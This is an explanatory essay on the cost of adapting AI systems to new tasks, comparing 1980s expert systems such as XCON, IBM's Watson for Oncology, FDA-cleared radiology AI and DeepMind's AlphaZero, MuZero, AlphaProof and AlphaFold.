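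Unlike MYCIN, PUFF, which interprets lung-function tests, was one of only two medical AI systems to reach routine use in the field's first decade. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) report in *PUFF* that Stanford researchers and physicians at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco had a small version working within a few months. The EMYCIN version grew to 64 rules, and the hospital's own version to 400. By 1983 PUFF had interpreted more than 4,000 cases, and physicians accepted about 85 per cent of its reports unchanged.

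The team had chosen the task carefully. A single laboratory produced nearly all the data, the measurements were already in a computer, and physicians tended to phrase their interpretations the same way each time. PUFF is therefore good evidence that a shell could produce a useful system, but weak evidence of how much work a system for the next hospital department would have taken.

The hospital ran PUFF without EMYCIN, because the shell needed a large research computer at Stanford. Programmers rewrote PUFF's rules as ordinary BASIC procedures for the hospital's minicomputer. EMYCIN had helped the physicians state their criteria, which they had previously failed to turn into an algorithm. But once they had written the rules down, they no longer needed EMYCIN, which suggests that most of the system's value was in its rules about lungs.

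### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its VAX computers. Each order typically combined about 90 parts from some 4,000, and many orders left out something essential or included parts that would not work together. Technical editors checked each order by hand and could not keep up, and three attempts to automate the job with conventional software had failed. John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University then wrote XCON, as Digital called it, a rule-based program that completed an order and worked out where each part should go.

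Even the engine was only partly general. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, notes that EMYCIN suited diagnosis and classification, whereas XCON, which did not use EMYCIN, reasoned forward from an order and its constraints to a workable design.

XCON was a clear commercial success. It was configuring over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders by 1986, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the saving at $25 million a year. But its rule base kept growing, from about 750 rules in the version Carnegie Mellon delivered in 1980 to 2,500 by 1984 and about 3,500 by 1986. Wright (1993) cites estimates as high as 6,000. Digital estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed every year.

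Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the prototype into the 1986 system took over 50 person-years. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 90,000 hours for some 2,800 extra rules, or roughly 32 hours per rule. This figure is crude because the hours also went into correcting old rules and making the program faster, but it differs greatly from the figure for the EMYCIN systems.

| System | Rules | Effort | Hours per rule |
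|---|---|---|---|
| CLOT, a prototype | about 60 | about 60 person-hours | 1 |
| SACON, a working adviser | 170 | about 4 person-months | 4 |
| XCON, in daily use, 1980–86 | from about 700 to 3,500 | over 50 person-years | about 32 |

The tasks differed in difficulty, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, much of the work on XCON went into corrections, rare cases and new products, and a prototype involves few of those. A prototype in a new field is therefore likely to make adaptation look like much less work than it will be.

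XCON needed many new rules to configure new types of computer, even though they came from the same manufacturer. By Bobrow and colleagues' breakdown, about 35 per cent of the 2,500 rules added to the original system dealt with these new types. That is some 875 rules, more than the whole first version contained.

In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account from 1984, Polit wrote that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. XCON's maintainers had no time for XSEL, a later, related system that helped sales staff put orders together, so Digital had to train more people. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. The company got better at building expert systems, and a group of four specialists produced two successful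 ones for other departments. But it improved by training scarce staff, which is a slow way to reduce the cost of the next system.

### Why a cheap shell did not make a cheap application

An expert system works only if someone can extract what a specialist knows and put it in a form the program can use. By the early 1980s, people working on expert systems called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Specialists rarely have rules ready for the program. At the start, they don't know what a rule should look like, and the knowledge engineer who writes the rules doesn't know the specialist's field.

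SACON's builders made the most progress when the knowledge engineer pretended to be EMYCIN. He asked the expert for each fact and rule in the order the program would need it, and the expert gradually learned how the program worked. The obscure cases came after that. PUFF's developers found that changing one rule sometimes unexpectedly altered the effects of others.

A shell did little to shorten this work. SACON's builders already had EMYCIN and still needed four person-months. Even with a free shell, a customer with a similar task would have spent about as much. Rules written for one field also didn't reduce the work in the next, so SACON's rules about metal fatigue were no help in writing CLOT's rules about blood. By contrast, each new use of the flip-flop, the standard circuit in digital clocks and computers, increased production volume and made the circuit cheaper for everyone else.

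Expert systems did much better on small tasks. Shadbolt quotes the AI researcher Alan Bundy, who described the typical British success in 1987 as a fault-finding system for one piece of equipment, with fewer than 100 rules, running in a commercial shell on a personal computer. Bundy had not expected such a simple mechanism to solve so many commercially interesting problems. Around then, Time magazine reported that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

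The best evidence that expert-system technology was more than a set of narrow products is that one company put it to two hundred uses. Shells had become a fairly general tool for small, stable tasks with known answers. Larger systems stayed expensive, and in *Trends in the marketing of expert system technology*, Teschler expected medium and large ones to remain work for specialists for at least the next few years. Texas Instruments was considering selling some of its in-house systems with about 80 per cent of the necessary knowledge included, which would have left each buyer to supply the rest. Shadbolt wrote that in Britain expert systems had hardly spread beyond the hundred largest listed companies.

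Counting applications would not have revealed this difference. Two thousand systems of 80 rules each are a poor guide to the cost of one system with 3,000 rules, because interactions between rules multiply as the rule base grows.

### From a quiz show to cancer treatment

IBM's Watson seemed to have avoided the bottleneck. In February 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* without anyone having written rules for each possible topic. The program analysed each clue to determine what type of answer it needed, then searched a large store of encyclopaedias, news stories and other texts for candidates, and many separate scoring routines checked each candidate against the evidence.

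Given the made-up clue "The Curies discovered this element in 1898 and named it after a country," a search might turn up radium, polonium and francium. All three are elements, so they pass the check on type. Francium scores badly on the date and the discoverers, radium scores badly on the name, and polonium scores well on everything. Watson combined such scores into a single confidence level for each candidate, using weights that IBM had tuned on thousands of old clues with known answers. It pressed the buzzer only when its confidence in the best candidate was high enough.

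Trivia suits this design unusually well. The answer is almost always written down somewhere, and the show's archive contains a huge number of questions with agreed answers. Neither is true of many decisions about cancer, where the evidence is thin and good doctors disagree.

A couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York supplied the knowledge for Watson for Oncology, which IBM began selling in about 2014. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT published in Scientific American, describes a session on bladder cancer. Three oncologists and five IBM engineers went through a series of clinical situations, deciding which treatments Watson should show in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) or red (not recommended). They had little evidence to go on for patients whose cancer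 had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision", the radiation oncologist Marisa Kollmeier said.

This was one meeting in a process that took months for bladder cancer alone. Later sessions would add real cases from the hospital, but those cases would train Watson on what the hospital's doctors preferred, not on which patients had lived longer. Watson's advice came from its training by the doctors, although it also searched the medical literature for articles to show alongside that advice.

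Training Watson to cover seven types of cancer took nearly six years, and the team then had to keep it up to date. Treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer once changed worldwide within a week of a conference presentation. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, admitted that updating Watson was a struggle because the team had to enter new literature and new cases each time. Digital similarly had to update its expert system whenever it released a new disk drive.

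Using Watson in another country took more work. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. The hospital could add its own treatments to Watson, but its doctors saw little point in having the system repeat back what they had taught it. The same adapted version was very useful to a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists. Doctors there followed its advice nearly 100 per cent of the time.

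### What the agreement rates measured

Most of the published evidence for Watson for Oncology consisted of concordance studies, which compare its recommendations with those of local doctors. In results from a 2017 cancer conference reported by BioWorld, doctors at a centre in Bangalore agreed with Watson in 96 per cent of lung cancer cases, 93 per cent of rectal cases and 81 per cent of colon cases, and doctors at a hospital in Bangkok agreed in 83 per cent of cases overall. In an unpublished Danish study, agreement was about 33 per cent, and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

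These numbers are hard to interpret as a measure of quality. If Watson reproduces the habits of one New York hospital, it will agree most with doctors who already share those habits and have the least to learn from it. Low agreement could mean that either Watson or the local doctors were wrong, and a concordance study cannot show which. At the time of the investigation, no completed study had measured Watson's effect on patients. All but one of the existing studies came from paying customers, had IBM staff among their authors, or both.

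Watson's recommendations matched local practice far better in some places than in others, so a hospital in a new country could not assume that they would fit. Danish oncologists complained that Watson put too much weight on American studies. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the literature it supplied included international journals, and IBM said that hospitals could customise the system.

Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* summarises a harsher assessment from within IBM, found in slides and documents from 2017 that STAT obtained the following year. According to these documents, one or two doctors trained Watson on invented cases that engineers had compiled. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, despite the drug's warning against use in such patients.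 Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that such advice came up only in testing and never reached a patient. It also defended the invented cases, arguing that standards of care change too fast for old records to reflect them. That may well be right, but it means someone had to keep writing new cases as standards changed.

### MD Anderson and the case for blaming the data

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build its own adviser with Watson. The project began with leukaemia and switched midway to lung cancer. The hospital spent more than three years and $60 million on it, much of the money on outside consultants, before shelving it. According to Scientific American, the hospital cancelled the partnership in February 2017.

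Lynda Chin, who had led the project and left before it collapsed, said her team spent a lot of time getting Watson to read medical records full of acronyms, errors and shorthand. They also had to work out how to test its safety and fit it into the working day of doctors and nurses. In her account, a lack of data finally stopped them. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few to show which subgroups respond to which treatments, and Watson had no network of hospitals supplying more.

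IBM disputed the conclusions people drew from this. One of its executives told BioWorld that the University of Texas audit behind much of the bad press concerned procurement and "was not an assessment of the technology". IBM described its relationship with MD Anderson as ongoing and planned to publish the pilot's results with the hospital. It said the adviser had reached almost 90 per cent accuracy, even with the change of disease. That figure is harder to interpret without an account of what counted as a correct answer. IBM also pointed out that Chin's project was separate from Watson for Oncology.

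Poor data and weak management plausibly explain part of Watson's failure. The audit found several breaches of procurement rules under Chin's leadership. The biomedical researcher Olivier Gevaert told BioWorld that access to data was the most important bottleneck for machine learning throughout American health care. If he is right, a better system might also have failed at MD Anderson.

The argument is less convincing for Watson for Oncology. Memorial Sloan Kettering had leading specialists, its own patient records and a close partnership with IBM, but its doctors still had to enter their preferences one cancer at a time. XCON also weakens the argument. Digital's managers nearly cancelled it three times, but they ended up with a well-run process in which a named person dealt with each kind of error. They also had a database of parts and a clear test of success, which was whether the configured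 computer worked, yet XCON was still expensive to maintain.

Cleaning up records is part of the adaptation cost whoever was to blame, so the question of blame hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy. It matters more for predicting whether that cost will fall. Better-kept records would make any medical system cheaper to introduce. But Chin's trouble with shorthand owed a lot to the language technology of the time, and language models have since made such text much easier to process.

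### Signs that a buyer could have checked

The Watson name was a poor guide to what the products sold under it had in common. IBM sold separate Watson packages for cancer treatment, genetic analysis and matching patients to clinical trials. In one feasibility study, the trial-matching product cut the time to screen a patient from 110 minutes to 24. But that result would predict success in choosing treatments only if most of the work could be reused, and in 2017 IBM had yet to integrate its various cancer products in routine care.

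Asking who did the work for each new field would have been more useful. For bladder cancer, eight people did it around a table, three of them specialists from one of the world's leading cancer hospitals. Visitors could see this while the product was still on its seventh cancer, and it was a warning that each new disease would need its own scarce experts.

It was harder to judge whether later applications were getting easier to build. Watson for Oncology covered seven cancers after nearly six years, or about one every ten months. By July 2018 IBM put the number at thirteen, which means six more in about ten months. The faster pace could have other explanations. IBM may have trained several cancers at once or put more people on the job, and the internal documents raise the possibility that it spent less effort on each. Hours of expert time per cancer, at a fixed standard of quality, would have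 settled the question. Bennett and Engelmore published such figures for SACON and CLOT, but the two systems differed in quality, so even those figures weren't directly comparable.

A buyer could also have checked whether outsiders had built a working application without the developer's help. By the late 1980s, companies were building small expert systems this way, buying shells and writing their own rules. XCON did not pass this test at first, because Digital depended on Carnegie Mellon for about a year after delivery. MD Anderson had IBM as a partner, $60 million and some of the best cancer doctors in the United States, but still did not get an adviser into routine use.

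## AI that reads medical scans: one method, many separate products

Developers of software that reads medical scans don't have to turn a specialist's knowledge into rules, the step that made expert systems so expensive. Instead, they collect scans labeled with the right answer, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and train a neural network to give the same answers. The method works for many diseases that are visible in an image. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, because AI would outperform them within five years. Companies have since used the method to build well over a thousand products, but a typical one looks for a single condition on a single type of scan.

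### Why each finding became its own product

During training, the network receives a scan as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability that the condition is present. A program compares this probability with the scan's label, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of scans. Little in this procedure is specific to medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to classify everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays to detect pneumonia.

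The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the update of 4 September 2026 brought it to 1,614 entries, 76 per cent of them in radiology. The number of entries is only a rough guide to the number of things AI can find, because one product can have several cleared uses and a new version of an old product can need its own clearance. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* reports, for example, that the Indian company Qure.ai has 26 cleared uses across nine products.

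Mesko (2026) notes in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that most of these devices took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. One such product, made by Aidoc, looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. According to the FDA (2026), the clearance covers adults' CT scans of the chest or abdomen taken with contrast dye. The software may flag a suspected tear so that a specialist looks at the scan sooner, but nobody may use it to make the diagnosis. The clearance does not cover scans taken without contrast, or looking for a blocked bowel on the same images.

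Developers traditionally had to start again with new data to cover a second finding. The DAMO Academy, a research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba, built separate models for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, bowel and oesophagus. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reports that finding and labelling cases, then training and validating a model, took two to three years at best for each new disease. Zhang Jianpeng, a main author of the bowel-cancer model, wondered whether the team could finish in a lifetime at that rate. In the United States, the maker also has to apply to the FDA. Aidoc had made 34 such applications by early 2026, according to *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, an entry in a database of 510(k) decisions.

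### Accuracy at the next hospital

A model that detects one finding may also do worse in a new hospital. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the disease than to a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, and kept the Indiana scans for testing. The figures below are AUCs for pneumonia on scans the networks had not seen.

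| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks from NIH and Mount Sinai each did clearly worse at the other's hospital. The combined network's AUC fell the most, from 0.931 to 0.815, but much of that fall came from a misleadingly high starting figure. About 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1 per cent of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH scan, using only the hospital's identity, gives an AUC of 0.861. Networks can easily learn to tell the hospitals apart, since one that the team trained to do so was right for more than 99.9 per cent of scans from those two sites.

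This shortcut is nearly useless within either hospital, where the combined network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. The network therefore recognised pneumonia about as well in Indiana as in the two training hospitals, but the shortcut did not transfer. A buyer who had relied on the 0.931 would still have been disappointed by the results in Indiana. The team confirmed the shortcut's role by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. A tenfold difference improved the results at the two training hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana scans included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise.

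A model's accuracy can also fall within the same hospital, so one successful validation there does not show that it will stay accurate. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which included patients from eleven more months.

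### Foundation models and broader products

The strongest evidence that this pattern is changing comes from DAMO RADAR, which the DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published in *Science* on 18 September 2026. It checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. The developers trained it on reports that radiologists had already written instead of asking doctors for labels. Earlier attempts matched whole scans with whole reports and missed small abnormalities. RADAR divides the abdomen into organs and matches each with the part of the report that describes it. To check for a condition, it compares the image with two descriptions, one with the condition present and one with it absent. In principle, a developer could add a condition by writing two more descriptions, if the training reports mentioned it often enough.

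RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on scans from its home hospital and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. That is a much smaller drop than Zech and colleagues found, although each outside centre could test only 68 to 136 of the conditions, so the two averages don't cover the same diseases. In a reading test, RADAR was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists. On 27,267 emergency scans, a setting it wasn't specially trained for, it reached an AUC of 0.904 across 17 conditions. The separate cancer models are still useful because several of them work on scans without contrast dye, which RADAR requires.

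In the United States, foundation models first reached the market as narrow products. *Aidoc secures FDA clearance for AI-powered rib fracture detection* (Shryock, 2025) reported in February 2025 that the FDA had cleared a device built on Aidoc's foundation model, CARE1. Aidoc called it the first of its kind. That device and the next, for aortic dissection, each covered one finding. In January 2026 the FDA cleared eleven findings together, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture, and a separate application soon added four more. Other cleared devices may also use foundation models, since public summaries don't always mention them. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* found that only two public 510(k) summaries used the term "foundation model" by May 2026, and neither was for the rib-fracture device.

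General language-and-image models could in time make even these specialised foundation models unnecessary. Anyone can upload a scan to a chatbot and ask for a diagnosis without training the model for that task. Such models have improved quickly on *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test of unusually hard cases. In its first version, published in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent of 50 cases correctly, trainees 45 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. By November, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* put Google's newest model at 51 per cent.

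The second version, from the summer of 2026, had 200 cases and also asked for a confidence rating. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 possible points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, got 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro had nearly matched the radiologists. Similar accuracy can produce very different scores. If each case is worth ten points, a reader who is confidently right about 120 cases and confidently wrong about 80 scores 400, while one who is confidently right about 110 and answers "I don't know" to the other 90 scores 1,100. Much of the remaining gap was therefore in knowing when to answer "I don't know", which matters a great deal if no doctor checks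 the answer.

Simpler tests have exposed a more basic weakness, which is that some models can answer questions about a scan without relying on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used 200 chest X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question, and radiologists were more accurate than every system. All 197 answers from one medical model were "yes", and a control system that received only the text answered "yes" 176 times. Both would have scored well on a set where most of the scans showed the finding. The two radiologists who read all 200 scans agreed on 81 per cent of them, so they were not a perfect standard either.

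### Technical work, proof and permission

Adaptation cost in this field has three parts: technical work to make the model perform well on a new finding, proof that it is accurate and safe enough for a particular use, and the regulator's permission to sell it.

Foundation models have mainly reduced the technical work. Shryock's article repeats a seller's estimate that they cut development from years to weeks, but the estimate fits DAMO's experience of replacing one model per disease with one for 146 conditions. Some technical work remains, since Aidoc still fine-tuned its foundation model on labelled scans of each finding. The FDA's summaries of Aidoc's two larger applications give some figures for the other two parts.

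| | Application with eleven findings | Application with four findings |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans for each finding | 280 | 280 |
| Different scans in total | 1,769 | 772 |
| Different scans per finding | 161 | 193 |
| Days from submission to clearance | 112 | 101 |
| Days per finding | 10 | 25 |

The amount of testing grew with the number of findings. Aidoc had just tested eleven findings successfully, but the FDA summary for its smaller application, *K253578 BriefCase-Triage*, shows that each of the next four still had a test of 280 scans, with three senior radiologists deciding the right answers. Aidoc reduced the work only by using some scans to test several findings. Review time depended much more on the number of applications. In the FDA's database of 510(k) decisions, the review of eleven findings took only eleven days longer than the review of four. Broad products can therefore need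 much less review time per finding, but they do little to reduce the testing required.

Testing each finding separately also doesn't show how often a scan will get at least one false flag. In the larger application, the false-alarm rates for the eleven findings ranged from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent and added up to about 27 per cent. If those rates hold in practice, a scan with none of the eleven conditions has between a 4 and a 27 per cent chance of at least one false flag, depending on how often the errors fall on the same scans. At the strictest setting Aidoc tested, the upper limit drops to 3.5 per cent, but the software then misses about 12 per cent of small-bowel obstructions. Unlike a single-finding product, one that covers many findings therefore also needs evidence of its combined false-alarm rate.

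A capability that is general in the laboratory can still reach the market as many narrow products. RADAR can look for 146 conditions, but each one that a company wanted to sell in the United States would need evidence and a clearance. Regulation is only part of what limits such a technology. The rules on clearance can change quickly, and some clearances now include a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees in advance to certain later updates, though neither of Aidoc's two larger clearances has one. The need for evidence would remain even without a regulator. Zech and colleagues' network would have been just as unreliable, and a careful hospital would still have wanted to test it, much as developers of driverless cars test them again in each new city. Proving that a product works takes less effort only when results from one finding or hospital reliably predict results in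 the next.

Software that drafts whole radiology reports is even harder to validate, because no fixed list of findings covers everything a report might mention. The FDA has given several such systems a Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but does not allow sales. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported in March that Cognita's chest X-ray model was the first generative AI to receive one, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in November. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking for advice on how to evaluate generative AI devices before and after they go on sale.

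### Use in hospitals and demand for radiologists

The number of clearances measures what companies are allowed to sell, but hospitals may use much less. DAMO's team built its first medical model in two weeks in early 2020 to assess COVID-19 on CT scans. The model served nearly 600 medical institutions and analysed more than 800,000 scans, or about 1,300 per institution in total. The Hangzhou hospital that helped develop RADAR performs 4,000 to 5,000 CT scans a day. The comparison is unfair to a tool built for one disease in an emergency, but it shows that a count of installations is a poor measure of routine use. Doctors at the Hangzhou hospital were still asking when they could have RADAR when it appeared in *Science*.

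Waiting for insurance payment can delay use further. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, made Aidoc's eleven-finding product eligible for an extra payment only in October 2026, nine months after clearance. AuntMinnie reports that the extra payment covers eligible inpatients for three years, so hospitals cannot yet count on it after that.

Demand for radiologists has not collapsed as Hinton expected. The Decoder describes them as still overburdened nearly ten years after his forecast, and notes that he has since retracted it because he had treated the profession as if it were only image analysis. Better tools need not reduce demand even for that part of the job. In RADAR's reading test, AI assistance cut the average reading time by 30.7 per cent, which would let the same doctors read about 44 per cent more scans. A hospital with a backlog may use all the time saved to catch up.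 Radiologists would therefore be busy if the tools hardly worked, but also if they worked well and hospitals had many more scans to read.

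## From AlphaGo to AlphaFold: when the method transfers and the trained system does not

Between 2016 and 2024, DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google owns, progressed from a program that plays the board game Go to one that predicts how proteins attach to DNA and drugs. It published how each system worked, so anyone can check which parts it kept and which it rebuilt. DeepMind reused the learning method from Go for other games almost unchanged, but it had to train a new network for each game. For proteins, it also replaced most of the method.

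| System | What it does | Kept from earlier systems | New or rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Plays Go | – | Networks trained on human games, with inputs designed for Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Plays Go, chess or shogi | Tree search and learning from self-play | Board and move encodings, and a new network for each game |
| MuZero (2019) | Plays the same games and 57 Atari games | Tree search and most of the learning procedure | A learned model in place of the rules |
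| AlphaProof (2024) | Proves mathematical statements | AlphaZero's style of learning | A proof checker, a translator and 80 million practice statements |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicts the shapes of proteins | Little beyond neural networks in general | Architecture, inputs and training data |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules | Overall layout and the archive of known structures | The two main modules |

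### Learning a game without human examples

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Some networks suggested promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training them on games between human experts and games the program played against itself. The networks also took inputs that programmers had designed for Go, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. AlphaGo won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. As with Deep Blue's victory at chess, these wins did not show whether the approach would work on other problems.

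A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same procedure to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It starts with random parameters and learns through self-play, which means playing both sides of millions of games. For any position, its network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the outcome on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Training then repeats these steps:

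1. From the current position, the program follows a line of moves. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average value of each move that led there.
3. After 800 such runs, the program plays a move, with the moves it explored most being the likeliest.
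4. When the game ends, the rules supply the result: 1, 0 or −1.
5. The program adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the results and its move probabilities come closer to the choices that the search made.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the quantity that training reduces in the last step is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *z* is the result, *v* is the network's estimate, π(*a*) is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave that move.

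Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search keeps finding good positions after that move and uses 400 of its 800 runs on it. Training moves the network's 10 per cent towards 50, the move's share of the runs. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves. The network plays better with search than alone, so it always has a slightly stronger player to copy.

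Like MYCIN's inference engine, the procedure doesn't depend on the subject, but here nobody has to write down what good play looks like. For a new game, the procedure needs only the rules, which determine what each move does and who has won.

### What each new game cost

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the knowledge the researchers built in for chess, shogi and Go. They encoded each game's board and possible moves, scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and capped the length of games. They kept the other search settings the same for all three games. They reported the final results in *AlphaZero* (2018).

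| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of input describing the position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can choose from | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% | Won 61% |

Chess was a fair test of the method because it suits AlphaGo's type of network less well than Go does. The rules of Go are the same all over the board, and a rotated or reflected position is equally valid, so AlphaGo could turn one position into eight training examples. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between kingside and queenside, so AlphaZero did not use them, even in Go. The 2018 matches were also more demanding than those in the first paper. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move instead of one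 minute a move, and AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings.

According to VentureBeat, the final training runs used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips and 16 newer ones. On the 5,000 older chips alone, chess took about 45,000 chip-hours and Go about 1.6 million. Training on one game did not reduce the computing needed for the next, because every network started from random parameters. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

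Most of the work of adapting the system had therefore moved from people to machines. SACON's builders had spent months writing rules for a single engineering task. For AlphaZero, people mainly had to describe the game's rules, and most of the expense was computing, which tends to get cheaper. But learning one game didn't reduce the computing needed for the next, as it would have if the trained system itself had been general.

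### From known rules to learned ones, and then to proofs

AlphaZero's search needs the exact rules of the game to work out what follows each move. The same requirement had made earlier planning programs of little use in robotics and industrial control, where nobody can write such rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement with MuZero, which they described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

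MuZero turns what it observes, such as the screen of a video game, into an internal set of numbers. Given those numbers and an imagined action, it predicts the immediate reward and the next set of numbers. From that next set, it predicts good moves and the likely outcome. This lets it search through imagined sequences of actions. The numbers don't have to describe the real board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best learning program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

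MuZero could search without being given the game's rules, but to practise it still needed a working game that responded to its actions. The version that Schrittwieser and colleagues designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. An emulator can easily supply that much play, but a robot arm would wear out motors and break things. MuZero also did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

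The proof-checking language Lean makes mathematics resemble a game. An unfinished proof is the position, each new step is a move, and Lean confirms when the proof is complete. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues used this setup to train AlphaProof in the style of AlphaZero, as they describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The main addition was a supply of problems. Self-play in chess produces endless practice from one starting position, but a theorem prover must be given theorems to attempt. A translator based on Gemini, Google's language model, turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written.

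At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and Nature Asia (2025) put their combined score at the level of a silver medallist. The approach now worked on problems very different from board games, but DeepMind still used a second system for geometry.

### Why proteins needed a different system

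A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does in the cell. Simulating the folding, much as a chess program simulates a game, is possible in principle but intractable even for moderate-sized proteins, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. A program also has no simple rule, like the one for checkmate, to confirm that the shape it has predicted is the real one.

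AlphaFold 2 therefore used neither self-play nor tree search. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory-measured structures. Its main inputs were the protein's own amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Relatives help because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. If one becomes larger, a smaller one may replace its neighbour. When a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, AlphaFold's accuracy dropped substantially.

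The architecture was also specific to the problem. One module, the Evoformer, passed information back and forth between the table of related sequences and a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids. It updated the pairs in groups of three because distances in space have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 units from B and B is 5 from C, A and C can't be 15 apart. A second module turned the result into 3D positions, treating each amino acid as a rigid body that it could move and rotate.

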